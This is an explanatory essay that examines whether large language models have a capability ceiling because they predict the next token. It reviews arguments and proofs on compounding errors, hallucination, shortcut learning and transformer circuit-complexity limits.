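# Do large language models have a ceiling because they predict the next token?

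## What a language model computes and why that might limit it

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, continues text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, repeatedly adjusting it until it assigns high probability to the words that come next. These programs can now hold conversations, write software and solve problems in mathematics, and researchers disagree about how far the method can go. Many argue that a machine built to predict text works so differently from a reasoning person that it has a ceiling, a level of performance that systems of this kind cannot exceed however much data and computing power developers add. Judging this argument, which is older than ChatGPT, takes some knowledge of what these programs calculate and what their training rewards.

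### Predicting and drawing

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, from a fixed vocabulary. It runs the input text through a stack of numerical layers to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a simple formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Almost all current models are transformers, which have a fixed number of layers and a mechanism called self-attention that lets the calculation at each position use all the tokens before it. One run through the layers is called a forward pass. After each pass, the program picks a token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the longer text through the layers again, so an answer of a thousand tokens takes about a thousand forward passes.

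In a simplified example, only three tokens could follow the text "The capital of Australia is", and the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.7, Sydney 0.2 and Melbourne 0.1. Sampling from these probabilities gives the right answer seven times in ten.

A setting called temperature, written T, reshapes the distribution before the draw. If the raw score of token i is z_i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

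This is the same as raising each original probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they sum to one. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, so the three numbers before rescaling are 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01. They sum to 0.54, so Canberra's new probability is 0.49/0.54, or about 0.907.

| Temperature | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.907 | 0.074 | 0.019 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
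| 2 | 0.523 | 0.279 | 0.198 |

As the temperature T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches one and the randomness disappears, but the errors may well remain. If the model had given Sydney a probability of 0.7, it would name the wrong capital almost every time at a temperature near zero.

### What pretraining rewards

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Developers feed the model real text, and at every position it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. An automatic procedure then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that actually came next would have received a little more probability. This procedure lowers a score called cross-entropy loss, or log-perplexity. Sebastian Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) illustrates the score with the sentence "I really like chocolate".

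Suppose each word is one token and, starting from "I", a model gives "really" a probability of 0.05, then "like" 0.4, then "chocolate" 0.02. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 3.00, 0.92 and 3.91. Their average, 2.61, is the log-perplexity. Raising e to that power gives the perplexity, about 13.6, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 or 14 equally likely words. Multiplying the three probabilities gives the model's probability for the whole continuation, 0.0004. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) presents this product as the standard definition of a language model's probability for a text, and training as the search for internal numbers that make the real texts as probable as possible.

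No amount of training brings the score to zero. If one writer in fifty ends that sentence with "chocolate", even a perfect predictor gives the word a probability of 0.02 and scores the same 3.91 when it appears. The loss that a perfect predictor would still have is called the irreducible loss. OpenAI tracks the log-perplexity of its own models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) but does not know how large the irreducible loss is for its data.

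The score also doesn't depend on whether the text is true. If a fifth of the people who write the sentence about Australia's capital name Sydney, the ideal probability for Sydney is 0.2, and a model that gave it zero because it is the wrong answer would score worse.

### Training for right answers

A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model, and companies rarely release one to the public. They train it further on examples of good answers, which is still next-token prediction but on more carefully chosen text, and on human ratings of its replies. Two later developments matter more to whether language models have a ceiling.

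A model can write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its answer. To multiply 17 by 24, it might write that 17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68 and the sum is 408. Each step becomes part of the input to the next forward pass, so the model can use its own partial results. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, traces the practice to work by Nye and colleagues in 2021 and by Wei and colleagues soon afterwards.

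The other is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Developers take problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or a coding task with tests. The model generates many solutions to each problem, and the program checks them. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the solutions that passed and lowers it for those in the solutions that failed, and the cycle repeats. A reasoning model is a language model trained further, mainly in this way, to use a long chain of thought.

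Pretraining optimises prediction, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards optimises correct answers. In the Australian example, training with a checker that accepts only Canberra pushes that answer's probability towards one, whatever share of writers believe in Sydney, so the model becomes worse at predicting what people write. A chain of thought earns full reward if it reaches the correct answer, even if no person ever wrote it. OpenAI also reports that chain-of-thought reasoning raises a model's capability drastically without reducing its perplexity. However, a reasoning model still produces its output as a pretrained model does, by drawing one token at a time from a distribution.

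### The argument for a ceiling

Different writers put the argument differently, but most versions fit this outline:

1. Training rewards a language model for predicting text.
2. Whatever the model writes is a series of draws from a probability distribution over tokens.
3. People reason in another way. They connect words to things, pursue goals, and can check a step against a rule instead of against what others tend to write.
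4. So there is a limit to what such a model can do, and more data and computing power will not lift it.

Stal, a software architect at Siemens, makes nearly the whole argument for a ceiling in *On the limits of large language models and the unattainability of AGI*. He argues that the prediction objective favours correlation over causal understanding, whereas human thought relies on feedback loops and contact with an environment, and that scaling alone cannot bridge the difference.

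Reasoning models challenge the first premise, since their later training rewards something other than predicting the next token. Defenders of the argument reply that this changes little. Federico Nanni of the Alan Turing Institute, in Live Science's *'Not how you build a digital mind'*, calls the written steps "still just next‑token prediction dressed up as a chain of thought". Some people who draw the opposite conclusion about the future of these systems partly agree with him. Raschka writes that pretraining gives the model its knowledge and later training gives access to it, and OpenAI describes the later stages as ways to elicit abilities the model already has. If they are right, a limit on what a model can learn in pretraining would also apply, at least in large part, to reasoning models.

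The best-known early statement of such a limit concerns meaning. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents people use them to evoke, and understanding as recovering the intent from the expression. They argue that a system trained only to predict strings cannot learn this relation, because it sees expressions but never intents. In their example, two English speakers stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, becomes very good at predicting one speaker's replies, then cuts the cable and takes that speaker's place. It handles small talk well. When the other islander describes a newly invented coconut catapult, the octopus can get by with "Cool idea, great job!" because similar messages drew that reply before. But when a bear attacks and the islander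 begs for a way to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot help.

Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, and it answered "You're not going to get away with this!" In this part of their argument they predict how well a model will perform, and any reader can repeat the test on a current chatbot. Their claim about meaning is harder to test, because a system could give excellent advice on bears and still lack intents in their sense.

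Bender and Koller also say that their argument does not cover systems trained on tasks that carry information beyond the form of the text. Their example is Java programs. Someone who sees only the code never learns what it does. But collections of code also contain unit tests, which pair inputs with outputs, and a learner equipped to interpret those tests could conceivably pick up the meaning of Java. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards runs the model's programs against tests and trains the model on the results. So, on Bender and Koller's own terms, the case against a base model does not automatically apply to a reasoning model trained this way.

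A year later, Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probabilities and without reference to meaning. Much of the paper is about harms, such as bias and text for which nobody is accountable. Their criticism of research is that high test scores may bring the field no closer to machines that understand language. In *Stochastic Parrots*, a post of May 2026, Bender describes the phrase as one attempt to make vivid what these models do when people use them to synthesise text. Neither the phrase nor the paper specifies a level of performance that models cannot pass, and much of that idea came from readers.

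In his 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, asked how machines could learn as efficiently as people and animals do, and how they could reason and plan. He proposed a different architecture built around a world model, an internal representation of how things are and how they change. A system can use this model to predict the results of actions. The headline of *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, ZDNET's interview about the paper, states that most of today's approaches "will never lead to true intelligence". LeCun's own design relies on prediction, but he doubts that predicting the next piece of text yields the kind of model that planning needs.

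Højer gives the argument a mathematical form. He treats a language model as a Markov kernel, a function κ that takes any text x up to a maximum length and returns a distribution over the next token. Logical reasoning would then show up as stability in κ. Rewording a problem without changing its logic should leave the distribution almost unchanged, and if a rule of inference leads from x to y, the model should satisfy κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ, with δ close to zero. Training fits the model to the statistics of its data and doesn't enforce either condition. Højer concludes that any logical consistency in the model comes from regularities in the data and is not guaranteed.

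### Three claims under one word

"Ceiling" runs together at least three claims, and a person can hold any of them without the other two.

Højer shows that nothing in the method rules out mistakes. This suggests that some will remain at any scale, but it doesn't show that they must. A system could still make mistakes and outperform every human expert, since people make mistakes too. How much the mistakes matter depends on how often they occur, whether they accumulate over a long task, and whether the system can catch them.

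A bolder claim is that a model can only recombine what people have written in its training text. New results would count against this, but only once "new" is defined. For example, the product of two particular eight-digit numbers may appear nowhere in the training data, while the method for finding it appears thousands of times. A model that multiplies them correctly has produced a new answer using a method that was already in the text. The interesting version of the claim is that a model can't produce methods or ideas that nobody has written down.

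Scaling can also bring poor returns, where models keep improving but each gain costs more than it is worth. This differs from a ceiling that no amount of scaling can pass, and it can change when chips get cheaper or a new training method arrives. OpenAI, which has a stake in the answer, expects its perplexity curve to flatten near the irreducible loss, but expects smaller gains there to bring larger leaps in ability.

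Some statements fall between these. Peiyang Song of Caltech, co-author of a survey of reasoning failures, told Live Science that "scaling alone is unlikely to resolve all reasoning failures". Scaling could still fix most of them, and some other change could fix the rest. A plateau in measured performance doesn't settle the matter by itself either, because it could come from any of the three, or from a test on which models already score full marks.

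### The missing step

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. The argument also depends on the assumption that a system trained to predict text can only learn methods that consist of imitating text, which its proponents seldom state. But a training objective scores a network's outputs and does not by itself determine how the network produces them.

Addition shows that next-token predictors can arrive at their answers in different ways. Text on the internet contains many lines such as "347 + 589 = 936", and a model lowers its log-perplexity by giving high probability to the right digits. It could do this by storing the sums in its training data. But there are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, and many will appear rarely or never, so the model would have to guess the rest. A network that had learned to carry digits from column to column would predict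 all of the sums well, including those absent from its training data. Both networks predict the next token and draw their answers from a distribution, but only the second computes that distribution by adding the numbers.

Højer's kernel definition also doesn't specify how a system maps contexts to distributions, so the system could use logic to do it. A pocket calculator, for example, fits the definition because it maps each finite string of key presses to a distribution that puts all its probability on one result.

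*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) gives two arguments against the word "just". The first is that a system's function can change. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started to optimise it for play. Likewise, a model that developers have tuned to answer questions is no longer merely a predictor. That may be a good reason to describe the model differently, but it is a weak argument against a ceiling, because a toy made of wallpaper cleaner still has the physical limits of the dough. The second argument is stronger against a ceiling. Of two models that both predict tokens, one may be good on baseball history and useless on baking, and "it predicts the next token" cannot explain the difference. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) makes the same point about its own experiments, in which three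 differently trained models diverged although the description fits them all. If the description doesn't distinguish between existing models, it is a poor basis for saying what every future model will be unable to do.

*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) distinguishes two procedures that are both called next-token prediction. During pretraining the model always receives the true preceding text, whereas during generation it receives its own earlier output, including any mistakes. A limit that arises in training would need a different remedy from one that arises in generation.

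None of this shows that models do learn the better method. Bender and Koller point to tests of BERT, a 2018 Google language model trained to fill in missing words. BERT did surprisingly well at judging arguments, but certain words in the examples hinted at the right answer. When Niven and Kao added a negated version of each example, so that those words appeared equally often with either answer, BERT's accuracy fell to chance. On another dataset, McCoy and colleagues found that BERT treated word overlap between two sentences as a sign that one followed from the other. It did significantly worse than chance on examples designed to make that shortcut fail. A shortcut that works on most of the data also lowers the training loss, so a developer who looks only at that loss may not notice whether the network has learned the shortcut or the better method.

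## Proofs about predicting one token at a time

The best-known mathematical argument for a ceiling is about how models generate text, not how they are trained. LeCun argues that because language models are autoregressive, meaning that each new token depends on the model's earlier output, errors accumulate until a long answer is almost certain to be wrong.

### Errors that accumulate

LeCun made the argument in 2023 in posts reproduced on a Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*. All possible answers form a branching tree, and only some of the branches are correct. Each new token has some probability e of leaving the correct branches. If these errors are independent and nothing can undo them, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is (1 − e)^n.

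If e is 1%, a 100-token answer has a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of being correct. At 1,000 tokens, the chance is about 0.004%. LeCun accepts that training can make e smaller but says it can't remove the problem, and he concludes that solving it requires giving up autoregressive generation. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he repeated this conclusion in September 2025.

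The algebra is right, but the limit depends on e. The chance of success falls to one half after about 0.69/e tokens, which is 69 tokens at an error rate of 1% and about 6,900 at 0.01%. The formula therefore gives a fixed ceiling only if e has some minimum above zero, and the argument doesn't show that it does. The argument also isn't specific to neural networks. It applies equally to a typist who gets one word in a hundred wrong and has no delete key.

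Independence is the easier assumption to challenge. LeCun himself called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025) in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* It fails in multiplication, for example. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, so mistakes elsewhere in the answer should not affect it. Yet *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) reports that models got the last digit right more often, and with more confidence, when the earlier digits were correct.

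Dependence matters because more answers are flawless when errors cluster. Suppose 1% of a model's tokens are wrong, but all of the wrong ones fall in 5% of its answers. The other 95% are then flawless, however long they are. The formula still holds without independence if e is the chance that a token is wrong when every earlier token is right, and if that chance is the same at every token. But then the overall share of wrong tokens is not enough to calculate e.

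The same dependence makes a bad answer worse. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a rough model in which the error rate at step t is q(1 + c)^(t−1), where q is the rate after a clean start and c is the effect of earlier errors. With q at 0.1% and c at 1%, the rate would reach about 2% by step 300. These numbers are illustrative, since the paper does not fit the model to data. The first mistake comes no sooner than it would if errors were independent, but more mistakes follow it.

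Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reject the idea that every token carries the same risk. They separate k "key" tokens, which depend on distant parts of the text, from the rest, which grammar and nearby words largely settle:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

Earlier studies put key tokens at roughly 5% to 10% of text. If 9% of 1,000 tokens are key, each with a 1% error rate, and the rest never fail, the chance of a correct answer is about 40%, compared with 0.004% if every token had that error rate. But at 10,000 tokens the same assumptions give about 0.01%, so a small share of risky tokens only delays the decline. The decline can stop only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the total number of tokens. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that it does, arguing that even a book-length argument involves a limited number of critical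 decisions, but they have not fitted any curves and describe their work as a synthesis.

They also cite a result on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where taking the most common of several sampled answers raised a model's score by 17.9 points. They treat this as evidence against uniform errors, but it is weak evidence, because voting would also work under LeCun's formula. If 37% of the samples are flawless and the others go wrong in many different ways, the right answer is still the most common one. The result does show that a mistake in one sample need not make the system's final answer wrong.

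### Errors that a system can repair

The assumption that nothing can undo an error matters more. Suppose that at each step, a system has a 1% chance of going off track if it is on track, and a 20% chance of getting back if it is off. In the long run, departures and returns balance. If p is the probability of being on track, then 0.01p = 0.20(1 − p), so p = 0.20/0.21, or about 95%. This long-run probability doesn't fall as the task gets longer.

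| Steps taken | No repair | 1% chance of repair per step | 20% chance of repair per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 90.9% | 95.7% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 56.6% | 95.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 50.0% | 95.2% |

Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that which column comes closest to real systems is an empirical question. A model cannot delete a token it has written, but it can write that the last step was wrong and try another. Under reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a chain of thought with a mistake that is later corrected gets the same reward as one with no mistakes. LeCun points out in his posts that a model trained on human feedback still produces tokens autoregressively. So does a reasoning model, but it can still correct its mistakes in later tokens.

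A system can only repair mistakes it notices. If one step in a thousand introduces an error that nothing later detects, the chance of avoiding all such errors over 1,000 steps is again about 37%, however well the system fixes the others. Models may also do worse after a mistake, because pretraining gives them little practice in continuing from their own errors. A commenter in the discussion of *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* objects that text unlike the training data need not be incoherent or false. Only experiments can establish how often models recover on long tasks.

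### A shortcut learned in training

*The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, by Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan, introduces a task on which training never produces a good next-token predictor, so more careful generation would not prevent the failure. LeCun's argument, by contrast, assumes that the model has learned to predict the next token well and then makes a mistake while generating text.

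The task uses a star-shaped graph, in which several paths lead out from a central node and one of them ends at a goal. The model receives a shuffled list of the connections, along with the start and the goal, and must write out the path between them. If the answer is 12, 31, 8, 40, the hard part is choosing 31, since the other paths also leave from 12. An easy way to find the path is to start at the goal and work backwards, because only one connection leads into each node.

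During training, the model always receives the correct path so far. To predict 8, it is given 12 and 31 and only has to look up the single connection that leaves 31. The same lookup gives every later node, so the model soon predicts them all without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this a Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from its trainer.

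That leaves the first step as the only one that trains the model to use the real method, and it is hard to learn from. Working back from the goal takes several lookups in a row, and the model gets no credit unless all of them are right. With ten candidate operations for each of five lookups, there are 100,000 combinations to search and no partial credit to guide the search. Under further assumptions, Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that the search time grows exponentially with the number of lookups.

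The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on up to 200,000 graphs. They also trained a pretrained version of GPT-2 and Mamba, which isn't a transformer. The models fitted the training graphs perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, their accuracy was about what guessing the first step would give, which is one divided by the number of paths, or 20% with five paths. When the researchers chose the first step at random, the models followed that path to its end almost every time.

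When the models had to write the path in reverse, from the goal back to the start, even those trained from scratch could solve the task. A second remedy replaced the correct path in the input with meaningless filler, so the model had to work out every node from the graph alone. This worked on some of the easier graphs, but in most cases the models could not even fit the training data.

The first remedy still uses next-token prediction on correct prefixes and changes only the order of the text. So the failure comes from the training method together with the order in which the solution appears in the data, and the same networks can represent the solution. Bachmann and Nagarajan observe that predicting the first node requires a hidden chain of thought, which the training text never supplies. A model that first wrote the path backwards as rough working would have only easy steps to take. They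 suspect something similar happens with stories, where an author may plan the backstory before writing the conflict that precedes it on the page, but they acknowledge that this is hard to test.

A person might also learn to copy if every exercise came with the solution filled in up to the next line, but most people would notice that they could start from the goal. The networks didn't learn to do this. The experiment is a reason to distrust next-token training on tasks that need planning, but it doesn't establish a ceiling on what such training can achieve.

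### What minimising the loss guarantees

Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove a result that supports the opposite conclusion. They consider tests for distinguishing a model's text from real text. Each test takes the opening of a real document and the next k tokens, which come either from the same document or from the model, and outputs 0 or 1. For example, a test might check whether each line of a calculation follows from the one before. The test's advantage is the difference between how often it outputs 1 for the model's text and for the real text, averaged over all positions in the documents.

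The theorem starts from a chosen tolerance ε, a window of k tokens, and limits on the size and running time of the tests. If a developer tries just two network sizes and minimises the next-token loss for each, then with probability at least 0.9 they will obtain a model on which no test within those limits has an advantage greater than ε. The model's size is of order k²(ℓ + k)/ε⁴, where ℓ is the largest allowed size of a test, and does not depend on the length of the documents.

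The proof shows that any successful test can be used to improve the model. If a test has an advantage of α, lowering the probability of the continuations it flags by a factor of e^(−α) and rescaling the rest cuts the next-token loss by at least α²/4k. A slightly larger network can contain the test and make this correction itself. So if moving to the larger network reduces the minimum loss by less than ε²/4k, no test can have an advantage above ε, whether or not the developer knows what the tests are.

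The conditions are demanding:

- The networks are recurrent neural networks, an older design that reads one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. The theorem does not cover transformers.
- Training has to find the lowest loss that any network of the given size can reach, measured over the whole distribution of documents. Real training procedures come with no such promise.
- Each test window follows a real document. The guarantee therefore covers errors that build up within k tokens, but not what happens once the model is continuing many pages of its own text.
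- The running time can be enormous, because its bound multiplies the tests' running time by (k·2^k)^O(k/ε²). With k = 10 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring the hidden constants, that factor is about 10^4010.

The star graph shows how much the second condition matters. A very simple test can check whether a path ends at the goal, so a large enough recurrent network with the lowest possible loss would have to pass it. Bachmann and Nagarajan's models had fitted their training examples, but their loss on new graphs was far above the minimum. Together, the two results show that the problem is in how networks learn, since the objective itself rewards the right method.

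Cao and Vempala's theorem guarantees that the model imitates its training text well. If every derivation in that text is correct, almost all of the model's derivations will be correct too, up to k tokens. The model will also reproduce errors that are common in the text. The theorem neither guarantees nor rules out a model that does better than its data.

Cao and Vempala also describe a task that no efficient left-to-right predictor can do. An example is completing the text "The prime factors of 49990139543 are" with the factors. A program that composes the whole sentence can pick two primes, multiply them and write down the result. A language model that is given the product has to factor it, and computer scientists generally assume that no efficient method exists for very large numbers. But a person or an ordinary computer given the same product would have the same difficulty.

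### Questions that no program can always answer

Several other proofs concern hallucination, in which a model confidently states something false. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli argued in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) that no language model can avoid it altogether. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues built on that argument in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), which presents hallucination as one of several barriers that scaling cannot remove.

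Their first proof uses diagonalisation, a technique Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They number all the models in some class and all the possible prompts, then write an answer key that contradicts model 0 on prompt 0, model 1 on prompt 1, and so on. Every model in the class is therefore wrong on at least one prompt, whatever its size or training.

The proof is valid, but we can learn very little from it about real questions. It builds the answer key from the models' own answers, without a reason to think that facts about capital cities or algebra follow such a key. Since the key is computable, some program outside the list of models gets every answer right. The same method would show that every human being hallucinates, because we could number everyone alive and write a key that contradicts person i on question i.

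A second theorem extends the result to infinitely many mistakes per model. The printed proof has a small error. The model to contradict is given by k mod (k + 1), which always equals k, so each model is contradicted only once. Going through the models in the order 0, then 0, 1, then 0, 1, 2, and so on repairs the proof, because each model is then contradicted infinitely often. The objection about the answer key still applies.

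The result about undecidable problems is more substantial because it concerns a natural question. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine whether any given program will eventually stop on any given input. Mohsin and colleagues infer that a language model that answers every such question yes or no must be wrong on infinitely many of them. If it were wrong on only finitely many, a programmer could store the corrections in a table, and the model and table together would do what Turing proved impossible.

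This limit applies to every computer program. It also applies to people if a program could in principle simulate human reasoning, which most researchers accept and some philosophers dispute. The proof assumes that the program always gives an answer. A cautious program could avoid ever being wrong by running the code for an hour, answering "it stops" if it stops, and otherwise saying "I don't know". Mohsin and colleagues count a refusal as a different kind of failure, incompleteness. That is fair for the halting problem, but an incomplete system is much less dangerous than one that makes things up.

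### Facts that appear only once

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues, including Vempala, address the more practical question of how often a base model must produce errors. They link writing a true statement to the easier-looking task of recognising one. Anyone can use a base model as a classifier by calling a statement valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. If that classifier makes many mistakes, the model must be giving a good deal of probability to false statements. They show that the model's error rate when generating text is at least about twice the classifier's error rate, minus corrections that are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities match the real frequencies.

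Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so knowing thousands of them does not help with the next one. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Their reasoning goes back to a statistical rule of Turing and I. J. Good, which says that the share of observations seen exactly once estimates the chance that the next one will be new. A base model that imitates confident statements about birthdays will also make them about people whose birthdays it has never seen, so it has to guess among 365 days.

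The bound doesn't apply to a model that may abstain. Such a model can answer the questions it knows and say "I don't know" to the rest, which makes it worse at imitating the training text but keeps it from giving false birthdays. A person who had to name a birthday for every stranger would also make errors. The bound therefore applies to base models that predict well, not to what further training can achieve.

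A theorem by Mohsin and colleagues overstates how hard it is to learn patternless facts. For m yes-or-no facts, an error rate ε and a failure probability δ, they claim that a model needs on the order of (m/ε²) log(m/δ) training examples. In their proof, they treat a number of examples known to be sufficient as if it were necessary. If each example states one fact correctly and the facts come up equally often, a system that memorises them needs about m ln(m/δ) examples to see them all. With ε at 1%, that is 10,000 times fewer than they claim. Their argument supports only the weaker conclusion that nobody can learn an arbitrary fact from data that do not contain it, and a model can avoid that limit by retrieving facts from a database.

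The way researchers score models also encourages guessing. Mohsin and colleagues list widely used tests, including GPQA and SWE-bench, that give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else. "I don't know" always scores zero, whereas a guess has some chance of a point, so a system trained to maximise its score should never abstain. If each wrong answer instead lost three points, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 75%. This cause of hallucination is unrelated to next-token prediction, and students taking multiple-choice exams respond to it in the same way.

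### What the prompt leaves out

Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, derives a ceiling from what the prompt reveals. Let Y be the desired output and X the prompt. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone sees the prompt, and I(X;Y) is the amount of uncertainty that the prompt removes. The reliability ceiling is the ratio between them:

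R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

Suppose a user wants one of eight equally likely designs, and the prompt narrows the choice to two. The prompt removes two of the initial three bits of uncertainty, so R* is 2/3. By the theorem, no model's output can carry a larger fraction of the information about Y. This follows from the basic rule of information theory that processing a message cannot add information about its source. "Reliability" here means a fraction of information, which differs from the share of correct answers. In this example, the best possible guess between the two remaining designs is right half the time.

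The bound applies to models of every architecture and size, and it applies for the same reason to a human designer given the same prompt. It does not limit performance on the tasks that matter most to the ceiling debate. Majumdar notes that R* equals 1 for arithmetic, formal proofs and fully specified programs, because the input determines which answers are acceptable. For factual questions, extra documents or tools can raise R*. A permanent gap remains only for tasks such as creative writing, where the right output depends on taste that no prompt can fully specify. R* also does not account for how hard an answer is to compute, so factoring a huge number has an R* of 1 even if nobody can do it.

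A second part of the paper returns to accumulating errors. In the June version, Majumdar assumed an error rate of at most ε per step and concluded that an output of L tokens fails with probability at least 1 − e^(−εL). This is wrong, because a model that never errs satisfies the assumption and never fails. The July revision, *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, replaces this result with one that assumes an error rate of at least ε at every step while the output is still acceptable, and that later tokens never undo an earlier error. LeCun's argument makes the same two assumptions, so anyone who doubts them for reasoning models has equal reason to doubt them here.

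Majumdar relaxes the second assumption by adding a perfect checker that inspects the text as the model writes and replaces a faulty passage with a sound one. An early error then raises the risk of later ones only until the next inspection. He expects this to help with code, where a checker can test syntax and types locally, but to help little with poetry, where the quality of a line may depend on lines not yet written.

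## Proofs about what written reasoning steps add

Most of the proofs above apply to any system that writes one token at a time. Other results depend on the transformer's design, particularly its fixed number of layers. They prove a limit on what a model can work out before it writes anything, and show how written steps lift it.

### What fits into one forward pass

In each layer, a transformer handles all positions at once, using only the previous layer's results. If each step of a task needs the result of the step before, the model has to fit all the steps into a fixed number of layers. As He, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ceiling of a Task*, a longer input adds calculations within each layer but does not add layers.

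Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, turned this observation into a theorem by comparing transformers with circuits. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which reads some bits and outputs one bit. A problem belongs to the class TC0 if circuits can solve it under these conditions:

- The depth, meaning the longest route from input to output, stays the same however long the input is.
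- The number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³.
- The gates compute AND, OR, NOT or majority, and each can read any number of bits. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that one forward pass can solve only problems in TC0, as long as the number of bits the model uses for each internal number grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. They attribute the limit to how much of its work a transformer does in parallel, and they suspect that any equally parallel design would share it. That would be a problem for developers, because parallel calculation makes training on huge amounts of text practical. In *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) survey the later work and regard circuits as the natural standard of comparison, since transformers also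 calculate in a fixed number of parallel stages.

TC0 circuits can count, sort, add up long lists of numbers, multiply and divide, so in principle a model could do even long multiplication in one pass. Researchers believe that other tasks are outside TC0, such as solving systems of linear equations and deciding whether one node leads to another in a network of one-way connections.

Nobody has proved that these tasks are outside TC0. The proofs of the limit assume that TC0 is smaller than NC1, a class whose circuits can grow deeper in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. Most complexity theorists accept this assumption. Even if it holds, the limit applies only to solving every case exactly on sufficiently long inputs, so a model may handle short cases easily. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their theorem does not cover a model that reads its own earlier output.

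### Five objects and a long list of swaps

Suppose five objects, A to E, stand in a row. A model reads a list of swaps and has to give the final order.

| Swap these positions | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 1 and 5 | E C A D B |
| 3 and 4 | E C D A B |
| 2 and 5 | E B D A C |

Counting how often each swap occurs isn't enough to work out the resulting order, because doing the first two swaps in the opposite sequence gives C A B D E instead of B C A D E.

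A model that has to answer at once could combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, then combine the pairs into fours, and so on. Eight swaps take three rounds, 1,000 take ten and a million take 20. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of swaps, while the model's number of layers stays fixed. With only four objects, a fixed number of layers is enough because the task breaks down into a few rounds of counting. Nobody has found a fixed-depth method for five objects. A 1989 theorem by David Barrington implies that a fixed-depth circuit for five objects would make TC0 and NC1 equal.

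The task is much easier for a model that writes down the order after each swap, because each forward pass needs only the latest order and the next swap. The list of swaps can be as long as the model's context allows, since each swap comes with a new pass through all the layers.

He and colleagues trained small transformers on a closely related task, in which each move rearranges several objects and there are 60 possible final orders. Four-layer models that wrote the order after every move were right every time on lists of up to 128 moves. When the researchers replaced the written orders with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as the 1.7% expected from guessing.

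They also trained models to give the order at every position without writing down any steps. Models with two layers could follow about the first 8 moves, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight about 110. Doubling the layers roughly quadrupled the number of moves they could follow, but every model eventually lost track.

### How many steps buy how much

A year after their first theorem, Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how a transformer's power grows with the number of tokens it may write before answering (*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, 2023). Some entries in the right-hand column depend on assumptions like the one about TC0 and NC1.

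| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can do | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | Five objects and any number of swaps |
| About log n | At most slightly more | One-way connections in a network |
| About n | Any task that needs to track only a fixed set of states, including the swaps | Tasks that need much more than n² time, or more than about n units of memory |
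| About n² | One-way connections in a network | Some harder problems with polynomial-time solutions |
| Any fixed power of n | Every problem solvable in polynomial time | Everything else |

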